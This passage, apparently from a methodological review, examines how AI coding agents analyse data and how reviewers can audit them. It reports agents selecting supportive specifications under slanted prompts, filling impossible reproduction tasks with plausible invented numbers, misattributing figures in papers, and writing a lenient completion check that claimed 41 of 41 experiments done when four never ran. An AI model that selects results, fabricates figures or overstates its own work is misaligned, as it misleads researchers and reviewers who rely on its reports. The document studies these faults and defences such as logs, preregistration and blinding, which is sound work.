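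Allen and Peterson suggest that a capable analyst sees more defensible paths and is better at reading what a user hopes to hear. That seems plausible, although some of the pattern could be arithmetic, since a model that is rarely right to begin with has few correct conclusions to lose. Their result is also somewhat at odds with the weak effect of Bertran and colleagues' enthusiastic prompt. The data may explain the difference, because an analyst can reach different conclusions without doing anything that looks odd when an effect varies by subgroup and over time. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) also found that selective behaviour depends on both the model and the context. The agents' choices in that study depended partly on statistical significance and partly on what the agents considered sensible.

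### Stable estimates, changed verdicts

A prompt can change an agent's conclusion without changing its estimates much. Alizadeh and colleagues divide an analysis into two layers. The design layer consists of the choices of measures, sample, model and method of inference that produce the estimates. The verdict layer is the step from those estimates to a claim. One possible verdict rule is that the data support the hypothesis if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant.

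One of two slanted prompts told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimate hardly changed, moving from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. Verdicts supporting the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 of 20 runs for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be due to chance. Human teams with anti-immigration views averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams, so if anything the agents were less affected by an assigned belief than people were by their own.

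The other prompt told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

| | Neutral prompt | Prompt to select supportive results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: estimates significantly below zero | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Claude Code: runs concluding that the data support the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex: estimates significantly below zero | 23.4% | 24.7% |
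| Codex: runs concluding that the data support the hypothesis | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Alizadeh and colleagues infer that the bias lies in interpretation, not estimation. Claude Code's verdicts clearly changed. But the percentages of significant estimates cover every specification that a run executed, and an agent can select the favourable ones without changing those percentages. With about 53 specifications per run and nearly a fifth of them significantly negative, a typical Claude Code run gave the agent around ten supportive results to cite, even under the neutral prompt. Bertran and colleagues required each agent to name one primary estimate, so any selection showed up in that number. This may be why the search prompts lowered the p-values in two of their three datasets.

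Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing verdict rules. Claude Code included an explicit verdict rule in 11 of 20 plans under the neutral prompt, but in only 8 of 20 under the selecting prompt. At least 10 of the 12 selecting-prompt runs without a rule concluded in favour of the hypothesis.

That can't be the whole explanation. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule reached a supportive verdict. Under the selecting prompt, at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule did, because at most 12 of the 18 supportive verdicts could have come from runs without one. Alizadeh and colleagues saw the agent loosen its criterion in three runs. In one of these, the agent adopted a rule after the fact and concluded that the hypothesis was supported because 16 of 18 estimates were in the hypothesised direction, without requiring them to be significant. So reviewers who find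 a verdict rule in an agent's plan still have to check whether the rule is reasonable and whether the agent followed it.

The finding rests on 20 runs per condition, one research question and, in effect, one agent, since Codex barely responded. Nobody gave the human teams a similar instruction, so people might behave the same way.

### Mistakes without a motive

Agents also make mistakes when nobody wants a particular answer. In Bertran and colleagues' neutral condition, the auditor rejected 5% of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 29% each for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 Coder. The reasons included invented output, the wrong estimand and missing measures of uncertainty. The auditor was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it might have favoured that model's runs. In just under 1% of analyses, the agent confused the direction of the effect, for instance by calling a hypothesis supported when the estimate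 pointed the other way. The auditor didn't reliably catch these errors, and the researchers corrected them with a simple program that compared signs.

Newer agents seem to do better. An AI review passed 86% of the analyses in Miao and colleagues' experiment, and *Inference after coding agents* gives a higher figure for a task of similar difficulty. But an analysis can pass review and still have faults. The AI-written summaries in SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026) describe a test on 220 data-science tasks in which most of the agents' solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as a data leak or improper validation. This was true of stronger models too. Reported accuracy tended to be higher for solutions with leaks, so a team that chose among agents by reported accuracy would tend to pick the faulty ones.

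Some mistakes amount to specification search that the agent doesn't treat as such. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Kucharski asked Claude Code whether a dataset on 100 people contained any interesting patterns. The agent tested all pairs of variables and presented the strongest result, that people with more education had fewer leisure activities per month, as statistically significant with p = 0.019. The answer wasn't dishonest, because the agent disclosed the search. But if the dataset had just ten variables, it would have 45 pairs, and 45 independent tests on pure noise would produce at least one p-value of 0.019 or less 58% of the time.

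A slanted prompt can also cause fabrication. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes agents that had to reproduce published results. For some results the data or code was unavailable, and the right response was to say so. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Code handled all of these impossible tasks correctly and Codex handled 90%. When the prompt encouraged them to confirm the published result, Claude Code's rate fell to 70% and Codex's to 60%, and the agents filled the gaps with plausible numbers, some taken from the paper itself. Overall accuracy did not fall for either agent, because the nudge did no harm on the possible tasks, so a reviewer who looked only at the overall score would have missed the problem.

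An agent can fail to match a published result because the paper leaves out details of its methods. Alizadeh and colleagues also asked both agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from the 2014 paper by Brady and Finnigan that had prompted the immigration project. With only the description of the methods, Claude Code matched the sign and significance of 68.6% of them and Codex 77.8%, but they matched hardly any to the last digit. With the original code, both matched them all. Four choices about the sample appeared only in the code, including how to treat the value 999,996, which meant "no answer" in the income data. In *Read Paper Write Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) likewise found that wrong estimates came mostly from papers that left out details of their methods, and less often from the agents.

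### What reviewers can infer from an unusual method

The weighted estimator in the coding trial could be a good idea, a response to something in the prompt or a mistake, and the reviewers can't tell which from the agent's report. Agents propose unusual methods even without encouragement. In the immigration experiment, Claude Code's main specification normally included both the share of immigrants in a country and the recent rate of immigration, but none of the 342 human specifications used the two together as the main variables. Claude Code's reason was that each coefficient would then measure the effect of one variable with the other held constant. Codex kept them apart because they are correlated, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Both reasons are reasonable, but the two approaches answer slightly different questions.

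Prompts also change which methods an agent uses. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select supportive results, its use of ordinary linear regression fell from 59.9% to 21.6%, and its use of standard errors that allow for related observations fell from 35.9% to 19.5%. A reviewer who saw a model other than linear regression in the finished report could not tell that the agent used such models more often when asked for a particular answer. Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers to disclose the exact prompts along with the code and data. Disclosure matters because a prompt can forbid the agent to mention its instructions, as their strongest one did.

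Asking the person who ran the agent is a weaker substitute. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. For each of four analytic decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the participants didn't know this. They followed the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. If the reviewers of the coding trial ask a colleague why the analysis weights tasks by their variability, they may hear the agent's argument presented as the colleague's judgement.

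## What reviewers can detect in a report, its code and its logs

Besides their colleague's account, the reviewers of the coding trial have up to three sources of evidence. The finished report describes the one analysis that the agent chose to present. The code shows what that analysis computed, including which rows it dropped. The log, if someone kept one, records everything the agent tried, in order, with its stated reasons. A reviewer can spot an unsuitable model from the report and a data leak from the code, but needs the log to find out how many analyses the agent tried before the weighted estimator.

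### Opposite conclusions from the same data

Miao and colleagues tested how much reviewers can learn from a description of the final analysis alone. They picked four questions on which researchers have disagreed: the effects of immigration on support for welfare programmes, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body-mass index. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, short paragraphs that told the agent what it believed. One was a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought immigration undermines support for redistribution. Every persona ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none asked for a particular result.

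Twenty agents ran under each persona, 160 in all, using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Each agent fitted its 100 specifications in ten rounds of ten, with all its earlier results in view, before choosing one to report. A 15-minute run cost about $1.68.

On the immigration question, the anti-immigration agents tended to report that immigration lowers support for welfare, and the pro-immigration agents tended to report that it raises support. Their average estimates differed by 0.020, or 2 percentage points of support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. Among 42 human teams with a known stance on immigration, the gap was 0.028. The agents disagreed far more than the humans about statistical significance. Dividing each estimate by its standard error gives a gap of 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the human teams. The agents' estimates also differed in the direction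 of their personas on the other three questions.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which broke any real link between immigration and attitudes. The opposing agents still disagreed, with a gap of 0.008. Since there was no effect left to find, this gap must have come from the agents' choices. Different estimands could not explain the disagreement on the real data either, because a gap remained when every agent had to use the same outcome and the same measure of immigration.

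These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that telling an agent what to believe has little effect. The ten rounds probably explain the difference. Opposing personas produced nearly identical results on all four questions in the first round, and the gap then widened steadily. Each round's prompt also reminded the agent to recall its perspective. An assigned belief may have a much larger effect when the agent can look at the results and try again than when it analyses the data only once.

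### How a series of good reasons adds up to selection

Miao and colleagues divided the final gap into two parts. They attributed its growth between the first and tenth rounds to exploration, meaning that the agents had searched in different places. They attributed the further increase, from the average tenth-round specification to the one each agent reported, to selection. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially on all four questions.

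The logs show that during exploration, two agents with opposing personas ran much the same simple regression and got much the same negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent noted that the estimates were consistently negative. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result, and decided to compare each country with itself over time. A reviewer would probably accept that reasoning, since it is a standard objection to comparing countries, but the anti-immigration agent could have raised the same objection and didn't.

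The choice of immigration measure followed a similar pattern. Estimates tended to be positive when the specification used the recent flow of migrants and negative when it used the total number of foreign-born residents. The odds of using the flow measure were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. Both measures are defensible, so a reviewer who sees only one report has no grounds to object to the measure it uses.

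### What the reviewers concluded

The reviewers worked from a structured summary of each analysis, which listed its outcome, sample, control variables, model and standard errors. Miao and colleagues consider this about as much detail as a reader gets from a typical publication. The reviewers' instructions were to pass any analysis that a competent applied researcher could defend, even if the reviewer would have chosen differently.

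An AI reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%). Miao and colleagues also had people with PhD-level statistical training review a sample of 40, with three reviewers for each analysis. A majority passed 31 of the 40 (78%). The human reviewers didn't know that an AI had produced the analyses or which persona it had. The AI reviewer's pass rates were similar for opposing personas.

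The 86% probably overstates the agents' performance a little, because another AI agent checked each analysis before the reviewers saw it and repaired its method of inference where necessary.

The human reviewers also agreed with one another only slightly. Their average agreement was 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They passed 69% of the analyses. These figures imply that two reviewers gave the same verdict about 70% of the time, compared with 57% if each had passed 69% of analyses at random. Whether an analysis passed therefore often depended on who reviewed it.

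Better reviewers would not have solved the main problem, since even reviewers who judged perfectly whether each analysis was defensible could still have passed a defensible one that an agent had picked from 100 to suit a belief. If a review passes selected and unselected analyses at the same rate, readers can't tell from a pass whether an analysis was selected. Miao and colleagues therefore propose the m-value, which measures how extreme a reported claim is relative to the other analyses that someone might plausibly have run.

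### Adding the code and the logs

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much an auditor gains from seeing the code and logs. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out a machine-learning project and write the paper. They invented a task so that neither system could have seen it in training. The task was to learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. They then looked for four faults.

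The first was choosing easy benchmarks. Given a list of 20 test datasets, Agent Laboratory picked the first four in about 80% of its runs, whatever order the datasets were listed in. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels when the prompt left out the best previous scores on each dataset. When the prompt included those scores, 47% of its choices came from the easiest group, compared with 18% without them.

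To look for data leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that even a perfect method should score only about 80% or 70%. They found no sign that either system had trained on the test data. The AI Scientist v2 nevertheless reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs. It had sometimes replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it made up, and its papers didn't always disclose this. A reviewer who knew the maximum expected score could have caught these three runs from the reported accuracy alone.

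The systems chose metrics arbitrarily, but there was no evidence that they picked whichever made their results look best. Agent Laboratory, for instance, reported one metric or two depending on which metric the prompt listed first.

The clearest fault was selection after the fact. Both systems choose which of several candidate experiments to pursue or report in an internal step that has access to the test scores. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results now had the worst test score. The AI Scientist v2 then chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time, up from 0% before the reversal. Choosing by test score inflates the reported score, just as keeping the best of 30 forecasting methods would.

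Luo and colleagues then gave an AI auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 200 projects for each fault. Half of them had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy from paper, logs and code | Faulty projects caught with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
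| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The auditor did no better than chance with the paper alone and was right about three-quarters of the time with the paper, logs and code. It always received the logs and code together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Luo and colleagues inserted some of the faults by hand, mainly leakage and metric misuse, and edited the logs to match. Faults that arise naturally may be easier or harder to find. A current model would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dates from 2025.

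Even with the logs, selection after the fact was the hardest fault to judge. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 proposals are truly better. If the other 900 look good only because of such selection, an auditor with the paper alone would clear 75 of the good proposals and 612 of the bad ones, so 11% of the cleared proposals would be truly better. With the logs and code as well, it would clear 73 good ones and 297 bad ones, and the share would rise to only 20%.

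A careful human reader can sometimes do better. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluation excluded out-of-scope selection.

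### Conditions written before the work exists

An auditor who looks for known faults still can't say whether unfamiliar research succeeded. *Into the Unknown*, a 2026 benchmark by Lee, Kim and colleagues, therefore has a scientist write down in advance what success would require. Ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US Department of Energy laboratories, contributed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nobody had done this research, so there was no correct answer to compare with.

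For each problem, the scientist described a direction and the conditions that a good follow-up paper would have to meet. An AI model turned these into a draft task description and two checklists, to which the scientists made 112 edits. One checklist covers the science and the other covers integrity, such as whether every number in the paper traces to a logged run. The agents saw all the conditions before they started.

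Some of the edits made it easier to grade methods that the scientist hadn't thought of. In a problem about modelling the forces between atoms, the draft checklist required a particular software setting. The revised version requires the physical property that this setting guarantees, zero energy for an isolated atom, and an agent can achieve it by any method. Another edit allowed the agent to justify its method from physics, chemistry or applied mathematics, where the draft had accepted only the literature on one kind of model. In a problem about choosing measurements efficiently, the draft required improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. The final version requires the new method to match the error of existing methods with no more than half the measurements on at least four of the five.

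Before seeing any results, the reviewers of the coding trial could similarly require that a new estimator target the within-developer ratio, that its 95% intervals contain the true value in about 95% of simulated trials, and that the agent log every estimator it fits. They could then grade the weighted estimator against these requirements without having used anything like it.

Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 papers. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, graded each paper four times. None of the papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The most common integrity failures were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85), and claims of work that the agent had not done (68). Of the 21 papers that passed, 11 came from GPT-6 Astra, 6 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 from Claude Opus 5.5.

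The grading was strict, since a paper failed if it failed a single item. If papers had needed to pass only 90% of the integrity items, 31 would have passed instead of 21. But six of the nine agents would still have had no passes, so the strict rule explains only a small part of the failures.

The logs also showed how agents missed gaps in their own work. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the runs and found lenient self-checking in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two sizes, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a completion check that took its list of experiments from the launch script. The check reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four planned experiments had never started. A reviewer would have had to compare the check with the original plan to notice the omission.

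Conditions set in advance have limits too. Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to criticise anonymised AI papers on their own problems, and compared the criticisms with the judge's findings. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' points about whether a paper had achieved its stated goal. The checklists covered about three-quarters of the criticisms about scientific quality and impact, and the judge agreed with 64% of those. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method, but the judge had counted the same passages as substantive engagement with the literature. Because the comparison started from criticisms, it reveals little about how often a paper would fail the checklists when a scientist would accept it.

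### Where the numbers come from

Alfaqeeh and colleagues went back to the released files and found that the judge had mostly failed papers for describing work that resembled what the agent did but didn't quite match it. One paper claimed 400 passes through the training data where the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repeated runs where there were nine. Commentators tend to describe failures like these as fabrication, but the judge almost never found hard-coded results. It also failed only 5% of the items on selective reporting, but this is weak evidence that selection was rare, because Luo and colleagues' auditor found selection hard to spot.

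Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of the 211 that were results, 53 had no proper support in the agent's files. For 47 of these, the same value appeared in the files, but for a different experiment, metric or run. For instance, one paper gave a standard deviation from another experiment as its method's average error. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were "wrong source" numbers like these, and concluded that misattribution is a much bigger problem than invention.

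Their own test is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. They slightly altered the reported numbers to make them wrong, and 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files. An agent's files contain so many numbers that an invented one could easily match by accident. One of the "wrong source" examples is a computing-overhead figure of 1.57, whose only match was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. The misreported standard deviation is a more convincing example, because an agent could plausibly have copied it from the wrong line.

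The practical lesson doesn't depend on how the errors arose. A reviewer who searches the files for a reported number and finds it has learned very little, because this test accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program:

1. It takes each number from the paper, along with the words around it.
2. It finds every matching value in the result files and scores how many words the sentence shares with that value's label and file name.
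3. It repeats the scoring for ten slightly different numbers.
4. It certifies the original number only if its score is high enough and beats all ten.

Of the 85 numbers the program certified, 78 were properly supported. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the numbers it left uncertified were fine, so a missing certificate is not a sign of error. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, recognised nearly all the supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7. Of 129 numbers not used to tune the program, the program and Claude both accepted 52, and 51 of those were properly supported.

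Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the benchmark's own checklists. It passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed 6. Both judges found the papers by OpenAI's agents the cleanest, which is some evidence against GPT-6 Astra having favoured its own maker's models. But the count of 114 failures depends a good deal on which model is the judge.

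### Tools that chart an agent's decisions

Tracing numbers doesn't show a reviewer which choices led to them. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that extracts those choices from a large collection of analyses. It uses language models to mark each stretch of code that implements an analytic decision and to link that code to any sentence in the report that mentions the decision. It then groups equivalent decisions from different analyses and puts rival options together at a "fork". If one competent analyst could do two options in a single script, the tool assigns them to different forks instead of treating them as rivals.

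Balaji and colleagues tried the tool on 204 AI analyses from Bertran and colleagues' experiments with the red-card data and 19 analyses by the original human teams. The text of the AI reports was enough to recover about 64% of the decisions in the code, compared with about 53% for the human reports. Some 7–9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the text. A reviewer with a fixed checklist would also miss some decisions. When Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions into 21 prepared categories, a third fitted none of them.

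Such a map can also show reviewers which choices matter. In this collection, how an agent estimated its standard errors best accounted for whether it declared the hypothesis supported. ForkSCOPE shows reviewers how much a fork affects the results but hides the direction in which each option moves them, so that reviewers judge each option on its merits. The only evidence for the tool so far is this case study, which shows what the tool can extract but not whether reviewers make better decisions with it.

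There is some evidence of that kind for a related idea. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, propose showing users the paths an agent could have taken along with the one it took. They ran a preregistered experiment with 48 novice analysts, who knew some statistics but not enough to work out the alternatives themselves. For each of two questions, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, participants stated their beliefs before and after seeing what they understood to be an AI's analysis. They saw a single analysis for one question and three or nine analyses of the same data for the other.

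To measure reliance on the AI, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues calculated how far participants had moved towards the displayed result:

weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief).

A value of 0 means the participant ignored the result, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The single analysis was always the most extreme of the nine, so a high value meant the participant had been misled. Participants relied on extreme results less when they saw several analyses, and they ended up closer to the middle of the range. When asked what they would try next, they rarely suggested a specific alternative. Seeing several analyses took more mental effort, and seeing nine was little better than seeing three.

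A display of three analyses would be quick to read but more work to produce, because the three were the lowest, middle and highest results, and someone has to run all nine analyses to find them. The alternatives also came from a benchmark that human experts had prepared. An agent that supplies its own alternatives may leave out the ones that undermine its result. Professional reviewers may also need less prompting than novices to think of other analyses.

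### What a complete log leaves open

Logs can be too long for anyone to read. In *Into the Unknown*, the median run by Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had 4,409 recorded steps. Large files were a problem even for Alfaqeeh and colleagues' automatic checker. Of the 135 submissions, 16 exceeded their 10-gigabyte storage limit, and another 15 had result files so large that the program ran out of time. Reviewers will usually have to sample a log, search it for particular events, or have another AI read it.

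Reviewers also need to know that the log is complete. Lee and colleagues' agents had clear instructions about which records to supply, but 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records. It is safer for the software that runs the agent to save every step automatically, somewhere the agent can't edit. That still won't reveal a separate, earlier session that the user didn't mention.

Suppose a complete log shows that the agent in the coding trial fitted only its weighted estimator, for reasons it had written down before opening the data. Reviewers can then rule out that it reported the smallest of thirty p-values. Even if the log is accurate, the estimator could still be wrong, because its weights are themselves estimates. With only a few completion times per task, some tasks will look steady by luck and get too much weight. If the formula for the standard error treats the weights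 as known, the standard error and the p-value will tend to be too small.

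## Fixing the plan before the results are known

Reviewers could require the agent to commit to its analysis before anyone knows the result, instead of trying to reconstruct its choices from a log afterward. In Gelman and Loken's notation, this replaces T(y; φ(y)), a test whose details φ depend on the data y, with T(y; φ), where they are fixed in advance. Scientists already do this through preregistration, Registered Reports and blind analysis.

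### Preregistration and Registered Reports

To preregister a study, a researcher writes down the hypotheses, design and analysis before collecting the data, and posts them on a site that records the date, such as the Open Science Framework. After collecting the data, the researcher runs and reports all the planned analyses, labelling any others as exploratory. According to *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, preregistration can also help when the data already exist, although readers then have to trust that the researcher hadn't looked at the results.

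Preregistration removes only the choices that the plan specifies exactly. If the plan is just to "remove outliers", the researcher can still pick any of the reaction-time cut-offs that Simmons and colleagues found researchers using. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* therefore recommends including analysis code and a mock dataset, since code can't run without a specific cut-off. Researchers can also depart from the plan without telling anyone, or leave a disappointing study unpublished.

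Undisclosed departures from preregistered plans are common. *Comparing dream to reality* checked early preregistered studies against their plans and found 14 that reported unplanned analyses. Only three of the 14 disclosed that all of these analyses were unplanned. Seven studies used a different statistical model from the planned one, and four of those disclosed the change.

Registered Reports also address the problem of studies going unpublished. Researchers send a journal their question, methods and analysis plan before they have results. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, and reviewers check once the study is done that the researchers followed the plan. The journal can no longer favour significant results, so researchers have less reason to hunt for them. Researchers and reviewers can still choose a poor question or method.

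*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may have picked the Registered Report format for hypotheses they doubted, which would explain part of the gap. But a 96% success rate would require almost every hypothesis to be true and almost every study to be large enough to show it. Scheel thinks Registered Reports plausibly reduce publication bias, false positives or both.

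The evidence for preregistration alone is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that had no preregistration. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. This suggests that the journal's review and its promise to publish matter more than the time stamp. Before anyone runs an agent's method, a review team could similarly promise to report the result.

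### Blind analysis

In a blind analysis, someone hides or scrambles the outcomes before the analyst gets the data. The analyst can still see which values are missing, which measurements look faulty and whether the code runs, and can keep changing the plan until everything works. The analyst then freezes the plan, receives the real outcomes and runs the analysis. This keeps the results from influencing any choice made before the outcomes are revealed, including choices nobody thought to write down, but it doesn't prevent changes afterward.

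Blinding also leaves more room than preregistration for correcting a plan. *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule* reports a psychology study that used both. The analyst found an inconsistency in the preregistered plan and had to depart from it, but the outcomes were still hidden, so they couldn't have influenced the change. After unblinding, the team found and fixed a typo in how the code labelled the stimuli, a correction they considered unambiguous.

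Other late corrections are harder to judge. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code carry out particle-physics analyses under a blinding protocol. The agents had a standing instruction not to look at the region of the data where the signal would appear. They built the analysis on simulated data and then tried it on a random 10% of the real data from that region. The software then stopped until a human approved the full run, requested changes or ended the project.

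One of these analyses measured how often Higgs bosons decay into pairs of tau particles, relative to the rate predicted by accepted theory. A value of 1 means agreement. The first full result was 0.34 ± 1.20. The agent had assumed a 35% uncertainty on the largest background, even though it had also measured that background directly. After it included the measurement, the result became 1.20 ± 1.13.

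The second treatment of the background is better. But the agent adopted it after seeing a low result, and might never have noticed the omission if that result had been 1.0. The two results are compatible, since they differ by less than the uncertainty on either. When an agent makes such a change after unblinding, reviewers should ask for both results and the reason for the change, which Moreno and colleagues provided.

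### Keeping the outcomes from an agent

A user could have an agent privately fit a hundred specifications in minutes, preregister the most favourable one and then pretend to run the study. The preregistration would be worthless, but its dates would look correct, because the time stamp records only when someone deposited the plan and not what the agent had seen by then. Reviewers therefore need someone other than the agent or its user to hold the outcomes until the plan is final.

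Even an agent that has never opened the data may know the outcomes from its training, as *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) warns. METR's result, for example, is public. In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) tested how much such knowledge matters by asking Claude to rank 100 genes as targets for cancer drugs, using only a table of measurements. Claude saw the gene names in one version and codes such as "Gene_088" in the other. On average, 16% of the top 20 genes differed between the two versions. In colorectal cancer, the well-known gene KRAS ranked first under its own name and fifth under a code. When Claude could see the name, it cited existing drugs that the table didn't mention.

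Some of the 16% could be ordinary variation between runs, but the remark about drugs must have come from training. Codes don't always hide an identity either. Cuccarese points out that a 42% mutation rate in colorectal cancer is enough to identify KRAS.

Software can enforce the freeze. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for brain-imaging studies in which an agent writes the plan and the software computes a cryptographic hash of it before reading any outcomes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so editing the file later would change the code. The experiment in *SlowLab* (2026) would not start unless the hashes of all 167 locked files matched. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) combined a similar lock with a log of deviations that the researchers could add to but not rewrite.

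Locking a plan doesn't help if researchers see the results early. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) planned to evaluate its sixty models only after all of them had finished training, but the software evaluated each one as it finished. The researchers therefore saw outcomes before they corrected a file. They disclosed this and reported no change to the scientific plan, but readers have to trust them that the outcomes had no influence.

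### Two proposals for research with AI models

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for studies that use AI agents instead of people as participants. Before collecting data, researchers record the exact model version, its settings, every prompt word for word, the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for handling refusals. They also confirm that data collection hasn't begun and disclose their pilot work, such as having tried fifteen prompts before settling on one. If they plan to check several models, they list them in advance and report them all. Most of this would also suit an AI analyst, since its model, settings and prompt affect the analysis too.

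Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it more necessary, because researchers can more easily try many versions in private. That is a good argument for a constraint, but the template is a weak one, since a researcher can fill it in while hiding forty pilot runs. Vaccaro concedes that researchers can lie, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier.

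Vaccaro's experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't test preregistration as a solution. It measured "anchoring", the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull estimates towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. The results ranged from reverse anchoring to effects stronger than people usually show. Vaccaro cites several comparisons of published studies as evidence that preregistration works, but one of them, *Preregistration in practice*, found neither smaller effects nor more null results in preregistered studies.

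Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, offer a stronger guarantee for a narrower case, research that uses a language model to produce or label data. A researcher can reword the prompt until the labels give the desired result. Under their protocol, the researcher instead takes four steps:

1. Settle the prompt, settings and analysis using current models.
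2. Preregister them, with an exact rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the frozen analysis on that model.

Nobody can have tuned a prompt to a model that didn't exist yet. In their study, the average wait from a random date would have been about two weeks.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and the correct share was presumably zero. In the other, models judged which day had fewer calories in 100 pairs of food diaries, and the correct answer was the second day about half the time. They tried 11 configurations of prompt and settings on 20 models, and counted a "hack" whenever at least 3% of reviews were judged AI-generated or the second day won at least 53% of comparisons. The next model blocked 17 of 23 hacks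 on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second. They also preregistered their own test, in which the next model blocked 6 of 7.

For the diaries, 53% is a low threshold. A one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%, and only two of the 44 hacks reached that. In the published results, 24% of all valid combinations of model and configuration reached 53%, while 27% of the hacks carried over to the next model. So a configuration that had worked on one model was hardly more likely than any other to work on the next. The protocol should achieve this, but the result also suggests that many of these hacks were chance fluctuations rather than successful tuning.

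A researcher could still preregister many configurations privately and report only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues reply that one registry blocks near-duplicates and another eventually makes every registration public.

The protocol couldn't make the p-value of 0.02 in the coding trial reliable, because a newer model would run the same code on the same completion times and get the same answer. For the p-value to be reliable, the agent would have had to choose its estimator without access to the real completion times.

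### A protocol for the weighted estimator

Suppose the team runs a second coding trial, and nobody has yet analysed its completion times. The agent again proposes weighting tasks by how variable their times are. The team could proceed as follows:

1. A colleague outside the project holds the real data. The agent gets a copy in which the colleague has shuffled the completion times among each developer's tasks, which hides any effect of AI.
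2. The agent develops its method on this copy, and may try as many estimators as it likes.
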